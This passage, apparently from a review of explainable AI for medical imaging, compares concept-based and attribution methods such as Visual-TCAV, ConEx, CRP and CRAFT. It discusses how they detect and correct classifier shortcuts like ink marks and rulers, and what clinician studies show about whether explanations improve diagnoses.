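Suppose a hospital collects photographs of irregular pigment to test the toy network, and doctors have inked most of the moles in them. The mean activations for (pigment, ink) are then (4, 4) instead of the (4, 1) we used earlier, and random photographs still average (1, 1). The difference is (3, 3), so the "pigment" vector gives both channels equal weight.

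We can follow this error through Visual-TCAV. The concept map adds the two channels, which gives 8 at top-left and 4 at bottom-right. Dividing by the maximum turns these into 1 and 0.5. Integrated Gradients correctly assigns 2 points to pigment and 1 to ink at top-left, and 1 to ink at bottom-right. The attribution for "pigment" is therefore

1 × (2 + 1) + 0.5 × (0 + 1) = 3.5

The logit is 4 and pigment's true contribution is 2. A developer would conclude that the classifier bases almost 90% of its melanoma score on a clinical sign, when half of the score comes from ink.

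Choosing different comparison images would fix this problem. A better attribution method would not, because the attribution step made no mistake. If the hospital compares its photographs with ones that have the same amount of ink but ordinary pigment, averaging (1, 4), the difference is (3, 0) and the vector represents only pigment.

*ConEx* suggests an optional step that does nearly the opposite. It excludes comparison concepts whose activations resemble the target concept's, to avoid confusing the two. This improved the paper's measures of concept quality. But in this network, inked skin with ordinary pigment would resemble inked moles, so the step could remove the images that separate pigment from ink.

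### Visual-TCAV on networks with a known answer

De Santis and colleagues tested Visual-TCAV in a setting where they could tell what the networks relied on. They adapted Kim and colleagues' caption experiment, keeping the same three classes (zebras, taxis and cucumbers) but replacing the captions with tags. Each tag was a letter in a coloured square, with a purple Z for zebras, a magenta T for taxis and a cyan C for cucumbers. The square's size and position in the photograph were random. They trained five networks, with tags on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training photographs respectively.

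To find out whether each network relied more on the object or the tag, the researchers tested it on 200 photographs per class with the wrong tag, such as a cucumber tagged "T" for taxi. A network that answered "taxi" must have relied mainly on the tag, and one that answered "cucumber" mainly on the object.

The attributions followed these results closely. As the share of tagged training photographs rose, accuracy on wrongly tagged cucumbers fell quickly and the attributions shifted from the cucumber to the T tag. For zebras, the attribution of the C tag rose as accuracy fell.

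TCAV was less informative about the same networks. It correctly showed that the network trained without tags was sensitive to the objects and not to the tags. But its scores for the objects were very similar across the first four networks, although those networks varied considerably in how much they relied on the objects. It also gave the C tag almost the same score in the networks trained with 25%, 75% and 100% tagged photographs. One would expect this weakness from a method that counts only the signs of effects, and combining the two families of methods corrected it here.

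The network trained entirely on tagged photographs ignored the Z tag and classified any image without a C or T tag as a zebra. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the Z tag almost no attribution. But it couldn't show that the prediction depended on the absence of the other tags, because a concept map can't highlight something that isn't in the image. The researchers established this dependence by testing the network's behaviour. A melanoma classifier might likewise call a mole harmless because it has no ink marks.

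The experiment was also easier than a medical one, because it had advantages that a test involving ink on a mole would lack. The researchers knew every concept that could matter. They compared photographs containing one tag with photographs containing the other tags, so the objects largely cancelled out and the vectors were probably clean. The tags were bright, and because their positions were random, they had no fixed connection with any part of the object.

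The correct answers used to test Visual-TCAV were also approximate. Accuracy on wrongly tagged images shows whether the tag or the object matters more, but not whether the tag should score 2 points or 3. The results are therefore better evidence that Visual-TCAV tracks large changes in a network's reliance on a concept than that its exact score for a single image is accurate.

### ConEx's scores

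*ConEx* includes more comparisons with other methods. Its main faithfulness tests add or remove pixels one group at a time, starting with those the heatmap highlights most. If the map is good, the class probability should rise quickly as pixels are added (the insertion test) and fall quickly as they are removed (the deletion test). Each test's score is the area under the probability curve.

FunnyBirds is a benchmark of computer-generated images of birds with five removable parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Because software draws the birds, it can remove a wing without leaving a grey patch. The benchmark scores explanations on whether they cover the parts that matter (completeness), rank them correctly (correctness) and distinguish between classes (contrastivity).

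The table shows the results for ResNet-50. All the other tests use ImageNet photographs. The concept tests reveal or hide whole concepts instead of pixels.

| Test | Common baseline | Best rival | *ConEx* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 54.8 (Grad-CAM) | 58.0 (IIA) | 59.1 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 12.7 (Grad-CAM) | 9.5 (IIA) | 8.5 |
| FunnyBirds completeness | 0.70 (Grad-CAM) | 0.76 (AblationCAM) | 0.78 |
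| FunnyBirds correctness | 0.56 (Grad-CAM) | 0.61 (AblationCAM) | 0.64 |
| FunnyBirds contrastivity | 0.68 (Grad-CAM) | 0.88 (IIA) | 0.92 |
| Concept insertion (higher is better) | 44.9 (ACE) | 48.2 (MCD) | 51.2 |
| Concept deletion (lower is better) | 10.8 (ACE) | 9.6 (MCD) | 8.7 |

(IIA is a relative of Integrated Gradients, AblationCAM measures the effect of removing each channel, and MCD is another method for discovering concepts.)

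*ConEx* comes first in every row, usually by a small margin over the best rival. Other attribution methods also improve when they replace relevance propagation inside *ConEx*. Grad-CAM's insertion score rises from 54.9 to 58.7, and its deletion score improves from 12.7 to 8.9. SHAP improves more, from 47.5 to 57.0 on insertion and from 15.5 to 9.8 on deletion. These results are the most direct evidence that adding concepts can make an attribution map more faithful.

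However, *ConEx* computes its concept weights by blanking out each concept's region, which is a small deletion test. It therefore builds its explanations using something close to the test that evaluates them, while Grad-CAM does not. Some of the improvement may come from the weighting rather than the concepts, and the paper doesn't separate the two.

*ConEx* has another advantage on FunnyBirds. The researchers supplied the five removable parts as its concepts, so its concepts already matched the way the benchmark divides up the bird.

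The absolute scores are also modest. Correctness is 0.5 plus half the rank correlation between the importance an explanation assigns to the parts and the actual effect of removing them. A score of 0.64 therefore means an average correlation of only 0.28, and Grad-CAM's 0.56 means 0.12. Even the best method in the table often ranks the five parts in the wrong order.

A fairer comparison is between versions of *ConEx* that use the same weighting and differ only in how they build their concept vectors. Building the vectors as Visual-TCAV does lowers the insertion score from 59.2 to 57.0 and worsens the deletion score from 8.3 to 10.6. The quality of the vectors therefore affects the final heatmap as well as the labels.

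But the pixel tests can't check the concept labels, because they score the final heatmap, which is a sum over all the concepts. Swapping the names "pigment" and "ink" in an explanation would not change the sum, so the insertion and deletion scores would stay the same.

*ConEx* introduces two other measures to check its vectors. One is the match with new examples, on which its ResNet-50 vectors average 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the best rival. The other is the cosine similarity between a concept's vector and the gradient of its class, where *ConEx* averages 0.28 and the best rival 0.23. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way.)

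Neither measure would necessarily reveal a mixed vector. The toy network's gradient is (2, 1). A pure pigment vector, (1, 0), has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it, while the mixed vector, (1, 1), has 0.95. The mixed vector scores higher because the network uses ink as well as pigment. The mixed vector would also match new examples better if those moles were inked too.

### Errors that a concept map reveals, and errors it hides

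Combining attribution maps with concept-based explanations can expose an error when the concept map puts the concept somewhere it obviously isn't. The mixed "pigment" vector produced a map with a value of 0.5 at bottom-right, where there was only ink on bare skin. A dermatologist could see at once that this isn't pigment and distrust the 3.5 points. TCAV would not have revealed the problem. The same kind of check showed that the "sideburns" vector responded to whole beards.

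Suppose the doctor inked only the mole, leaving no stray mark. The logit is 3, with 2 points from pigment and 1 from ink. The mixed vector's map highlights only the top-left quarter, which looks correct. The method still wrongly credits "pigment" with all 3 points, but the error isn't visible in the map.

In Visual-TCAV and *ConEx*, a concept's map is a weak check on its attribution score because both methods use the same vector to draw the map and to select the channels that receive attribution. If two features always appear in the same place, a vector that mixes them will produce a sensible map but the wrong score. Medical concepts are especially prone to this error because the signs within a skin lesion often overlap.

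A concept map also can't show whether a concept's contribution has been measured correctly, since a poor attribution method could double the contribution it assigns to ink without changing the map. The map can't show a concept that nobody tested. A bright cell may also reflect something outside the area it appears to cover, as can the box drawn around a prototype.

Changing the image can expose some of these hidden errors. If someone digitally removes the ink from the mole, the logit falls from 3 to 2. Pigment's true contribution stays at 2, but the mixed vector's credit for "pigment" drops from 3 to 2. Since the pigment didn't change, the vector must have included ink. This check works even when the two features share every pixel, but someone has to suspect ink first.

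## Whether combined explanations expose shortcuts that maps miss

An explanation can be faithful and still fail if the person reading it doesn't notice the shortcut. The papers that introduced Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) and CRAFT, the two methods that find and locate a network's own concepts, both report testing whether people notice. Their classifiers worked on everyday photographs, and the participants made no medical diagnoses.

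### Did the black border matter?

Achtibat and colleagues fine-tuned two VGG-16 networks. For one, they drew a thick black border around training pictures from 30 classes, so the border became a clue to the label. For the other, they drew it around every training picture, so it gave no clue. They then explained both networks' predictions on test pictures with borders. In the examples they used, cropping out the border lowered the first network's logit by at least 20% and changed the second's by less than 2%, so they knew which network relied on the border in each example.

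The researchers recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and assigned 25 to each of five explanation methods. Each person saw 14 explanations, seven from each network, and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. They also rated their confidence and how clear the explanations were.

| Method | Correct answers | Confidence | Clarity |
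|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

When the border mattered, people using CRP said so 89.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% for Grad-CAM and 53.7% for Integrated Gradients. When it didn't matter, they correctly said so 72.6%, 52.6% and 49.7% of the time, respectively. So even with CRP, people wrongly said the border mattered in more than a quarter of the cases where it didn't. With Integrated Gradients, they did about as well as chance.

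The ratings were a poor guide to performance. Participants were most confident with Integrated Gradients but gave the fewest correct answers with it. They rated CRP the least clear even though it worked best, so a hospital that chose the method its staff found clearest would have rejected CRP.

Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation sometimes strongly highlighted the border for the network that ignored it, even though a border should suit heatmaps because it is always at the edge and never overlaps the object. SHAP understated the border's influence on the network that used it, because the border ran through so many patches that hiding a few of them made little difference to the output.

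Achtibat and colleagues caution that the participants were lay people whose technical knowledge may have varied, and who knew about the border in advance. Noticing a shortcut that nobody has mentioned is harder. The CRP group also saw a suggested text label for each concept, which software generated and the researchers refined where necessary. No group saw CRP without labels, so some of CRP's advantage may come from the labels.

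### Learning to predict the classifier

In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues set a task that doesn't mention any particular shortcut. Participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and an explanation of each, then predicted the classifier's answers on seven new images without explanations. They did this three times. The "utility" of an explanation is their average accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

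The task had three versions. The first used a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, the second used leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and the third used a classifier that makes complicated errors on red foxes and kit foxes.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Best attribution method on each task | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
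| ACE (concepts found by clustering) | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

The husky column is the most direct evidence for combining maps and concepts, because it compares the same concepts with and without their locations. Maps alone scored 1.34, concepts alone 1.38, and both together 1.53. By the last session, people who had trained with the full version of CRAFT correctly predicted 95.5% of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9% for those who had trained without explanations.

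On leaves, CRAFT's advantage over the best heatmap was only 0.02. On foxes, CRAFT lowered participants' accuracy to 49.4%, about the level of guessing, and no method beat having no explanation. Perhaps the husky classifier relied on one cue that people could name once they had seen it, while the errors on foxes had no such cause.

The small differences are weak evidence. Each CRAFT condition had 22 to 32 participants, and the scores for the attribution methods seem to come from an earlier study with the same procedure, so the groups may have differed.

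Fel and colleagues also tested whether people could recognize CRAFT's concepts. They showed 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other volunteers five image crops, one of which belonged to a different concept, and asked them to find the intruder. The experts were right 70% of the time and the others 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Splitting concepts into sub-concepts raised these figures to 75% and 67%, but the improvement for experts was not statistically significant. The concepts are clearly more than random collections, but even the experts often failed to find the intruder.

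### Watermarks and whiskers

After finding a shortcut, a developer needs to know what else depends on it. Achtibat and colleagues examined a photograph that a VGG-16 network had correctly labelled "safe", as in a strongbox. The heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark. CRP identified the channels that contributed most within that band, and their reference pictures showed that these channels detected white lettering. After switching off the 20 most relevant channels one after another, the researchers concluded that the lettering helped the network but that the network could recognise the safe without it.

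Next they searched in the other direction, from one of the channels to the classes that relied on it. These included whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. Many photographs in these classes had similar watermarks, some so faint that a person could easily miss them. The heatmap of the safe did not show that other classes, such as mops, had the same problem.

The channel also responds to a puma's whiskers and to spider webs, so deleting it would remove a shortcut from several classes but a legitimate feature from two others. Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting only the classes that use the shortcut.

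In a skin-lesion classifier, they found a comparable channel that responded to the colourful sticking plasters in some of the photographs. To test its influence, they inserted the network's internal activations for a plaster while it processed 160 photographs without one. The scores shifted, in some cases enough to change the diagnosis. Replacing the activations for plasters with those for bare skin shifted the scores in the opposite direction. This is stronger evidence than a heatmap because it shows what happens to the diagnosis when the concept is added or removed.

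### Searching thousands of medical images

Large medical collections contain too many images for anyone to inspect every explanation, so Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, grouped explanations automatically and looked for unusual groups. They grouped explanations of a ResNet-50's melanoma predictions in two ways, by comparing the heatmaps and by comparing how much relevance each channel received, regardless of position.

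The search that compared heatmaps and the search that compared channels both found the black circle that a microscope leaves around the lesion in some of the photographs. Only the channel search found rulers. Photographs with rulers formed a clear group in the channel comparison but were scattered in the heatmap comparison.

The toy melanoma network shows why. Moving the stray ink mark from the bottom-right quarter to the bottom-left changes the heatmap, but pigment and ink still contribute 2 points each, so the two photographs match in a search by channel but not in a search by position. The black circle, however, is always in the same place, so position is enough to find it.

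Concept-based explanations can also miss a shortcut. The researchers brightened chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, and the network learned to use the brightness. Grouping the X-rays by channel relevance revealed this easily, but examining individual channels did not, because none stood out and their reference pictures didn't make the brightness apparent. A heatmap would be no better, since the brightness isn't confined to one part of the image.

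An earlier paper, *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023), found a subtler shortcut in networks that estimate bone age from X-rays of children's hands. Radiologists often place a lead letter "L" beside the hand to mark the side of the body. The dataset's creators had scaled all the hands to a similar size, which made the letter look larger beside a younger child's hand, so the networks could estimate age from the letter's size. The researchers discovered this by examining concepts with CRP, but grouping the explanations automatically did not reveal it.

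These results are about searching a collection, and they don't show that someone looking at the right heatmap would miss the shortcut. In the earlier project, about 24% of the relevance fell on rulers in a VGG-16 network for skin lesions, and about 30% fell on the "L" in a separate VGG-16 network for hand X-rays. An attentive viewer might well notice that much. An unusual group could also be a rare but valid sign of disease rather than a shortcut, so a doctor still has to judge.

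Once someone has found a few affected images, a concept vector can find more. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* ranks images by how far their activations lie along the vector:

score = v · a(x)

Here *v* is the vector for the artefact and a(x) is the image's activations. For pacemakers, which are more common in X-rays of enlarged hearts, the ranking had an AUC of 0.98 in a late layer of VGG-16 but only 0.70 in an early one. It also identified images whose pacemakers were not recorded in the existing labels.

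### Training the shortcut away

Correcting a classifier is a practical use for both kinds of information: the concept identifies which images to fix, and the location identifies which pixels. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues fit a concept vector to the artefact, use it to outline the artefact in each image, and retrain the network's last layers with a penalty for relying on the outlined area:

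penalty = (|g| · M) / (‖g‖ × ‖M‖)

Here *g* is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the pixels, and *M* is a mask that is 1 at the artefact's pixels and 0 elsewhere. The penalty is large if the prediction is sensitive mainly to the artefact.

To measure the effect, the researchers cut artefacts out of some images and pasted them into the test images. The table shows VGG-16 before and after correction. The skin results come from one network, which they corrected for markers, plasters and rulers in turn.

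| Artefact | Relevance on the artefact | Accuracy with the artefact pasted in | Accuracy on the original test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin marker | 18.4% → 14.6% | 71.8% → 72.4% | 80.1% → 79.9% |
| Plaster | 45.5% → 15.7% | 71.5% → 74.5% | 80.1% → 79.9% |
| Ruler | 24.2% → 8.5% | 68.7% → 71.8% | 80.1% → 79.9% |
| "L" in hand X-rays | 29.6% → 9.6% | 62.2% → 65.7% | 78.6% → 78.5% |

The correction barely reduced accuracy on the original images, but it raised accuracy on images with the artefact by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. That accuracy remained well below normal, partly because a pasted plaster can cover the lesion.

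The fall in relevance is less impressive than it looks, because the penalty directly discourages the network from using the outlined area. Relevance can also be a weak measure of whether a correction worked. Another correction method in the same paper adds the artefact's vector to the activations of all the training images, which teaches the network to ignore it. For the "L" in a ResNet-18, this raised accuracy from 66.6% to 74.4%, the largest gain for any real artefact. Yet relevance on the letter only fell from 23.3% to 21.4%, so a developer who checked the correction with heatmaps would have thought it had failed.

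The penalty can raise accuracy more when the shortcut is stronger. The researchers also added a line of text to 10% of the melanoma photographs in the training data. With the text on every test photograph, ResNet-18 was 35.6% accurate, and the penalty raised this to 75.7%. But the penalty also lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on the original test images from 89.5% to 84.8%, and it helped VGG-16 less, raising its accuracy on the photographs with text from 19.1% to 32.4%.

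### Removing a concept without retraining

A cheaper option is to remove the artefact from the activations while the network is running. If *z* is the average activation of images without the artefact and *v* has length 1, the corrected activations are

a′ = a − v × [v · (a − z)]

This sets the amount of the artefact to its normal level. It works well if the vector is pure, but the toy network shows that a mixed vector can also remove pigment. Suppose photographs without ink have average pigment and ink values of (1, 0), and a photograph of a melanoma without ink has values of (2, 0), for a logit of 4. The pure ink vector, (0, 1), doesn't change these values. A vector that mixes pigment and ink equally changes them to (1.5, −0.5), and the logit drops to 2.5 although there was no ink to remove. On the original toy photograph, the mixed vector changes the values from (1, 2) to (0, 1), removing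 all of the pigment and half of the ink.

Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, found this kind of damage in real skin-lesion classifiers. Their vector for light reflections also responded to pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis. They compared removing artefacts from every image with removing them only when the network first predicted a class associated with the artefact, much as Achtibat and colleagues had suggested. The corrections for clean photographs covered reflections, plasters and skin markers. These are the accuracies:

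| Network | Test photographs | No correction | Every image | Affected classes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Clean | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Reflection added | 50.1% | 45.1% | 59.5% |
| VGG-16 | Clean | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% |
| VGG-16 | Reflection added | 20.1% | 56.8% | 47.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Clean | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Reflection added | 57.9% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

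Correcting every image seriously harmed performance on clean photographs in all three networks. Selective correction avoided most of this harm and usually also worked better on photographs with reflections. The exception was VGG-16, which reflections affected so badly that correcting every image helped more. The choice therefore depends on how often the hospital expects the artefact, as well as on how pure the vector is.

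### Editing concepts at the Mayo Clinic

A concept bottleneck model lets a developer edit its named concepts. Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026), at Iowa State University and the Mayo Clinic, tried this in *Beyond Explanation*. They translated the activations of an existing ovarian ultrasound classifier into the embedding space of BioMedCLIP, a medical counterpart of CLIP. They then used the translated activations to predict 34 concepts, such as solid components and ascites (fluid in the abdomen), and made the diagnosis from those concepts.

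When the model makes a mistake, an algorithm looks for the smallest edit that would correct it:

1. Rank the concepts by how strongly the score of the correct class responds to each one.
2. Set the top concept to 0 or 1 and check whether the prediction becomes correct.
3. If not, try every combination of the top two concepts, then the top three, and so on up to a limit.
4. Add the edited concepts and the correct diagnosis to a new training set, and use it to retrain the final layer.

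The gains were small. On 644 images that differed from the training data, accuracy rose from 0.740 to 0.753, or about eight more correct images, and the AUC stayed at 0.839. On ordinary test images, accuracy stayed at 0.850, below the original classifiers' 0.890. On a chest X-ray benchmark, accuracy rose from 57% to 59%. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

Thapa and colleagues say that the edits separate causal concepts from spurious ones. An edit that changes the prediction shows that the model depends on the concept, but not whether it should depend on it. The algorithm also doesn't check that the edited concepts match the image. In a bottleneck version of the toy network, if setting irregular pigment to 1 weren't enough to correct a missed melanoma, the search might also set ink to 1, even if the photograph showed no ink. Retraining on that example could strengthen the shortcut.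 The researchers had medical experts review the edits, which is sensible but takes up some of the time that the automation saves.

The model also doesn't show where its findings are in the image. Thapa and colleagues call this a key limitation and attribute it to clinical notes that describe a whole examination without linking each finding to a particular image. If the model reports a solid component, the doctor can correct that entry but can't see whether it was based on the mass or on a text annotation on the scan.

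## Whether explanations help doctors, or validation should take their place

A doctor reading a heatmap has to guess what the network used as evidence in the highlighted region. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam warn that this guessing invites confirmation bias. For example, the toy melanoma network's heatmap highlights the mole. A doctor who finds irregular pigment there will probably assume that the network relied on it, although ink supplied a third of the score in that quarter.

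Ghassemi and colleagues would rather have developers test a classifier thoroughly, both on data like its training data and on data from elsewhere. Doctors similarly accept some drugs because trials show that they work, though nobody fully understands how.

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, agree that validation is important but think better explanations can avoid the problem. Like Rudin, they object to maps that mark a region without giving a reason. If the software names a clinical sign and outlines it, the doctor can check the outlined area for that sign.

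### A classifier that names and outlines its findings

To build such a system, the researchers asked 14 dermatologists to annotate 3,611 photographs of melanomas and ordinary moles. The dermatologists chose signs from a fixed list, such as "grey patterns", and outlined each one. The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 to predict the signs. The system diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma signs, so it is a concept bottleneck model with a very simple final step.

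Training also pushed the Grad-CAM map for each sign towards the dermatologists' outlines:

loss = (error in predicting the signs) + 10 × (1 − 2AH / (A + H))

Here *A* is the map and *H* is the outline. The fraction is 1 when they match perfectly, so the second term penalises a network that finds the right sign in the wrong place.

The doctor sees a sentence such as "strong evidence of grey patterns" and a white outline around the most important region. The dermatologists who advised on the design rejected the usual rainbow-coloured heatmap because it hid the lesion.

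The system's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on ordinary moles) was 81%, and a standard ResNet-50's was 80%. Its average Grad-CAM value was 35.9 times higher inside the lesion than outside it, compared with 4.1 times for the standard network, so the new system probably relied less on rulers and other objects on the surrounding skin.

This closes only part of the gap. The diagnosis follows from the named signs, but a detector called "grey patterns" could still respond to ink on the mole, and its outline would look correct. The dermatologists also knew each diagnosis when they chose the signs, so their labels may reflect the diagnosis as well as what is visible, and the network could have learned from both.

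Doctors often disagree about which signs a lesion shows. When Chanda and colleagues compared the signs that pairs of clinicians chose for the same lesion, the average overlap was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the overlap between clinicians and the AI was 0.27. A doctor will therefore often see an explanation that differs from their own, even when the AI is as good at finding signs as a colleague.

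### Three rounds with the same lesions

The researchers tested the system with 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists. Each diagnosed 14 lesions, half of them melanomas, plus one repeat. In the first round they worked without AI. At least two weeks later they saw the same lesions with the AI's diagnosis, and at least two weeks after that they saw them with both the diagnosis and the explanation. Nobody told them the lesions were the same.

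| | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 10) | – | about 7.5 | about 7.8 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 10) | – | about 6.7 | about 7.0 |

The AI's diagnosis clearly helped, but adding the explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. With the explanation, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same.

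Confidence and trust rose significantly. Chanda and colleagues put the increases at 12% and 18%, which seem large for a change of about a quarter of a point on each scale. They probably averaged the percentage change for each reading, which gives extra weight to low starting scores, since a rise from 2 to 4 counts as 100%.

The agreement figures help explain why accuracy barely moved. With only two possible diagnoses, a doctor is right when agreeing with a correct AI or disagreeing with a wrong one. If the AI is right about a share *p* of the lesions, then

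doctor's accuracy = p × (agreement when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (1 − agreement when the AI is wrong)

With *p* at about 0.81, the figures in the table imply that doctors' agreement with correct predictions rose from about 80% to 82%. For every 100 lesions, doctors would have gained about 1.5 correct diagnoses by following correct predictions more often, and lost about 0.9 by doing the same with wrong ones. These are rough estimates, and the increase in agreement with wrong predictions was not statistically significant on its own.

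The formula also shows a problem with studies of this kind. When the AI is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will tend to raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand the AI any better. A doctor who copied the AI every time would have scored about 81%, well above what the clinicians achieved with explanations.

Doctors trusted the AI no more when it was certain (6.95 on average) than when it wasn't (6.96), even though the explanation's text distinguished "strong evidence" from "some evidence". Ideally, an explanation would make doctors trust the AI more when it is likely to be right. Trust depended slightly on whether the AI gave the same reasons as the doctor. Where both had diagnosed melanoma, the correlation between trust and shared signs was 0.23. That could be sensible, since shared reasons are some evidence that the AI is working properly,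 but it could equally be the confirmation bias that worries Ghassemi and colleagues.

Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy gained slightly more from the explanations. Those who rarely used it did best with the plain diagnosis, and their accuracy fell most when the explanation appeared. A list of technical signs may be of little use to someone who can't recognise them.

### A small gain in accuracy

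*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same team, did find an improvement. In the study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 lesions each, first with the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with an explanation as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain.

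For a doctor reading 16 images, a gain of 2.8 percentage points is less than half of one additional correct diagnosis. Most of the evidence comes from the 51 dermatologists who took part through a webcam and improved from 77.8% to 81.0%. The 25 who used a dedicated eye-tracking device improved from 84.0% to 86.3%, which was not significant in such a small group. Unlike the earlier study, this one found no link between experience and benefit.

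Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why explanations helped this time. Participants only had to make a diagnosis, without rating their confidence and trust. The AI was more accurate, at 86.5% on its main test set. The software also showed only the explanation it was most confident about, whereas the earlier version showed several. If this last reason is correct, shorter explanations may be better.

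Some of the gain could have come simply from the dermatologists agreeing with the AI more often, since the AI was again probably more accurate than they were. They disagreed with it in 109 of 753 readings before they saw explanations and in 95 afterwards. They also always saw the explanations second, after already diagnosing the same lesions once.

The eye movements show that the dermatologists didn't just accept the AI's answers. With the plain AI, their eyes settled on an average of 14.2 points when they agreed with it and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, these figures were 16.7 and 22.7. The dermatologists seem to have looked more closely when they disagreed, and the explanations added to their work. But eye tracking can't show whether they were checking the sign named in the explanation or just reading more text.

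The researchers had also changed the classifier in a way that matters for the reply to Ghassemi and colleagues. The new version has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the signs, so that it can learn from photographs without annotated signs. The diagnosis therefore no longer has to follow from the signs. The network could correctly report "grey patterns" but diagnose melanoma for another reason, so the version that improved accuracy gives a weaker guarantee that its explanations are the real reasons for its diagnoses.

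Neither study shows that combining location and concept is better than using one of them, because both compared the full explanation with no explanation. No group saw only the outline or only the named sign, and Chanda and colleagues acknowledge in the first study that they can't separate the effects. In the earlier experiment, which did compare methods, Concept Relevance Propagation was better than heatmaps at revealing a black border, but the participants were lay people who made no diagnoses.

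### Fifty-one studies with clinicians

The review by Ud Din and colleagues is broader, though most of its 51 studies concern attribution maps. The table shows how many studies measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
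| Perceived usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The review counts 23 of 34 results for diagnostic decisions as positive, but in some of them it credits the explanation with the effect of the AI's prediction. In a trial by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and SmoothGrad maps. The review lists the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, though the maps added only 0.8 points, which was not significant. Of the decisions that doctors changed because of an explanation, 31% changed for the worse.

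Other careful studies of maps were no more favourable. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer AI, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians were less accurate with the detailed versions than with the simplest one. In an experiment with 16 readers, colour-coded maps did not change orthopaedists' accuracy.

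Ud Din and colleagues conclude that attribution methods improve doctors' opinions of AI more reliably than they improve doctors' decisions. They find concepts and examples more promising, including similar past cases and counterfactuals (altered images that would have changed the AI's answer).

How reliable this evidence is depends on the quality of the studies. The reviewers judged each study on five criteria. Meeting four or five meant a low risk of bias, three a moderate risk and fewer a high risk. They then adjusted for size, rating studies with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk and those with 10 to 19 as moderate. Only eight studies had a low risk of bias in the end, against 13 with a moderate risk and 31 with a high risk. These add up to 52, so the reviewers must have miscounted somewhere. They admit that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary.

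The best-rated evidence for explaining by example is a 2022 experiment by Mertes, Huber and colleagues with 118 participants. Counterfactuals beat LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Although the experiment is included in a review of clinicians, its participants were not medical experts, so it can't establish what helps a radiologist. The other results for examples come from small groups. In one study, showing 16 readers similar cases raised their accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%.

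In the largest study of concept-based explanations, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations of fetal ultrasound scans useful in about three-quarters of cases. This is clinicians' opinion, the same kind of evidence that makes heatmaps look good. For prostate scans, ten radiologists rated attribution maps poorly, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places, and a companion study found that such maps didn't help radiologists detect lesions. When seven radiologists used an interactive concept-based system, their understanding, trust and scoring accuracy all improved. However, the studies differed in their AI systems and designs, and seven radiologists are too few by the review's standard.

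### Three radiologists who did much better with maps

By contrast, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) found a clear benefit from explanations. Three radiologists read 912 CT images with and without Grad-CAM. With it, accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading time fell by about 25%. The change in accuracy would mean about one error instead of about 30.

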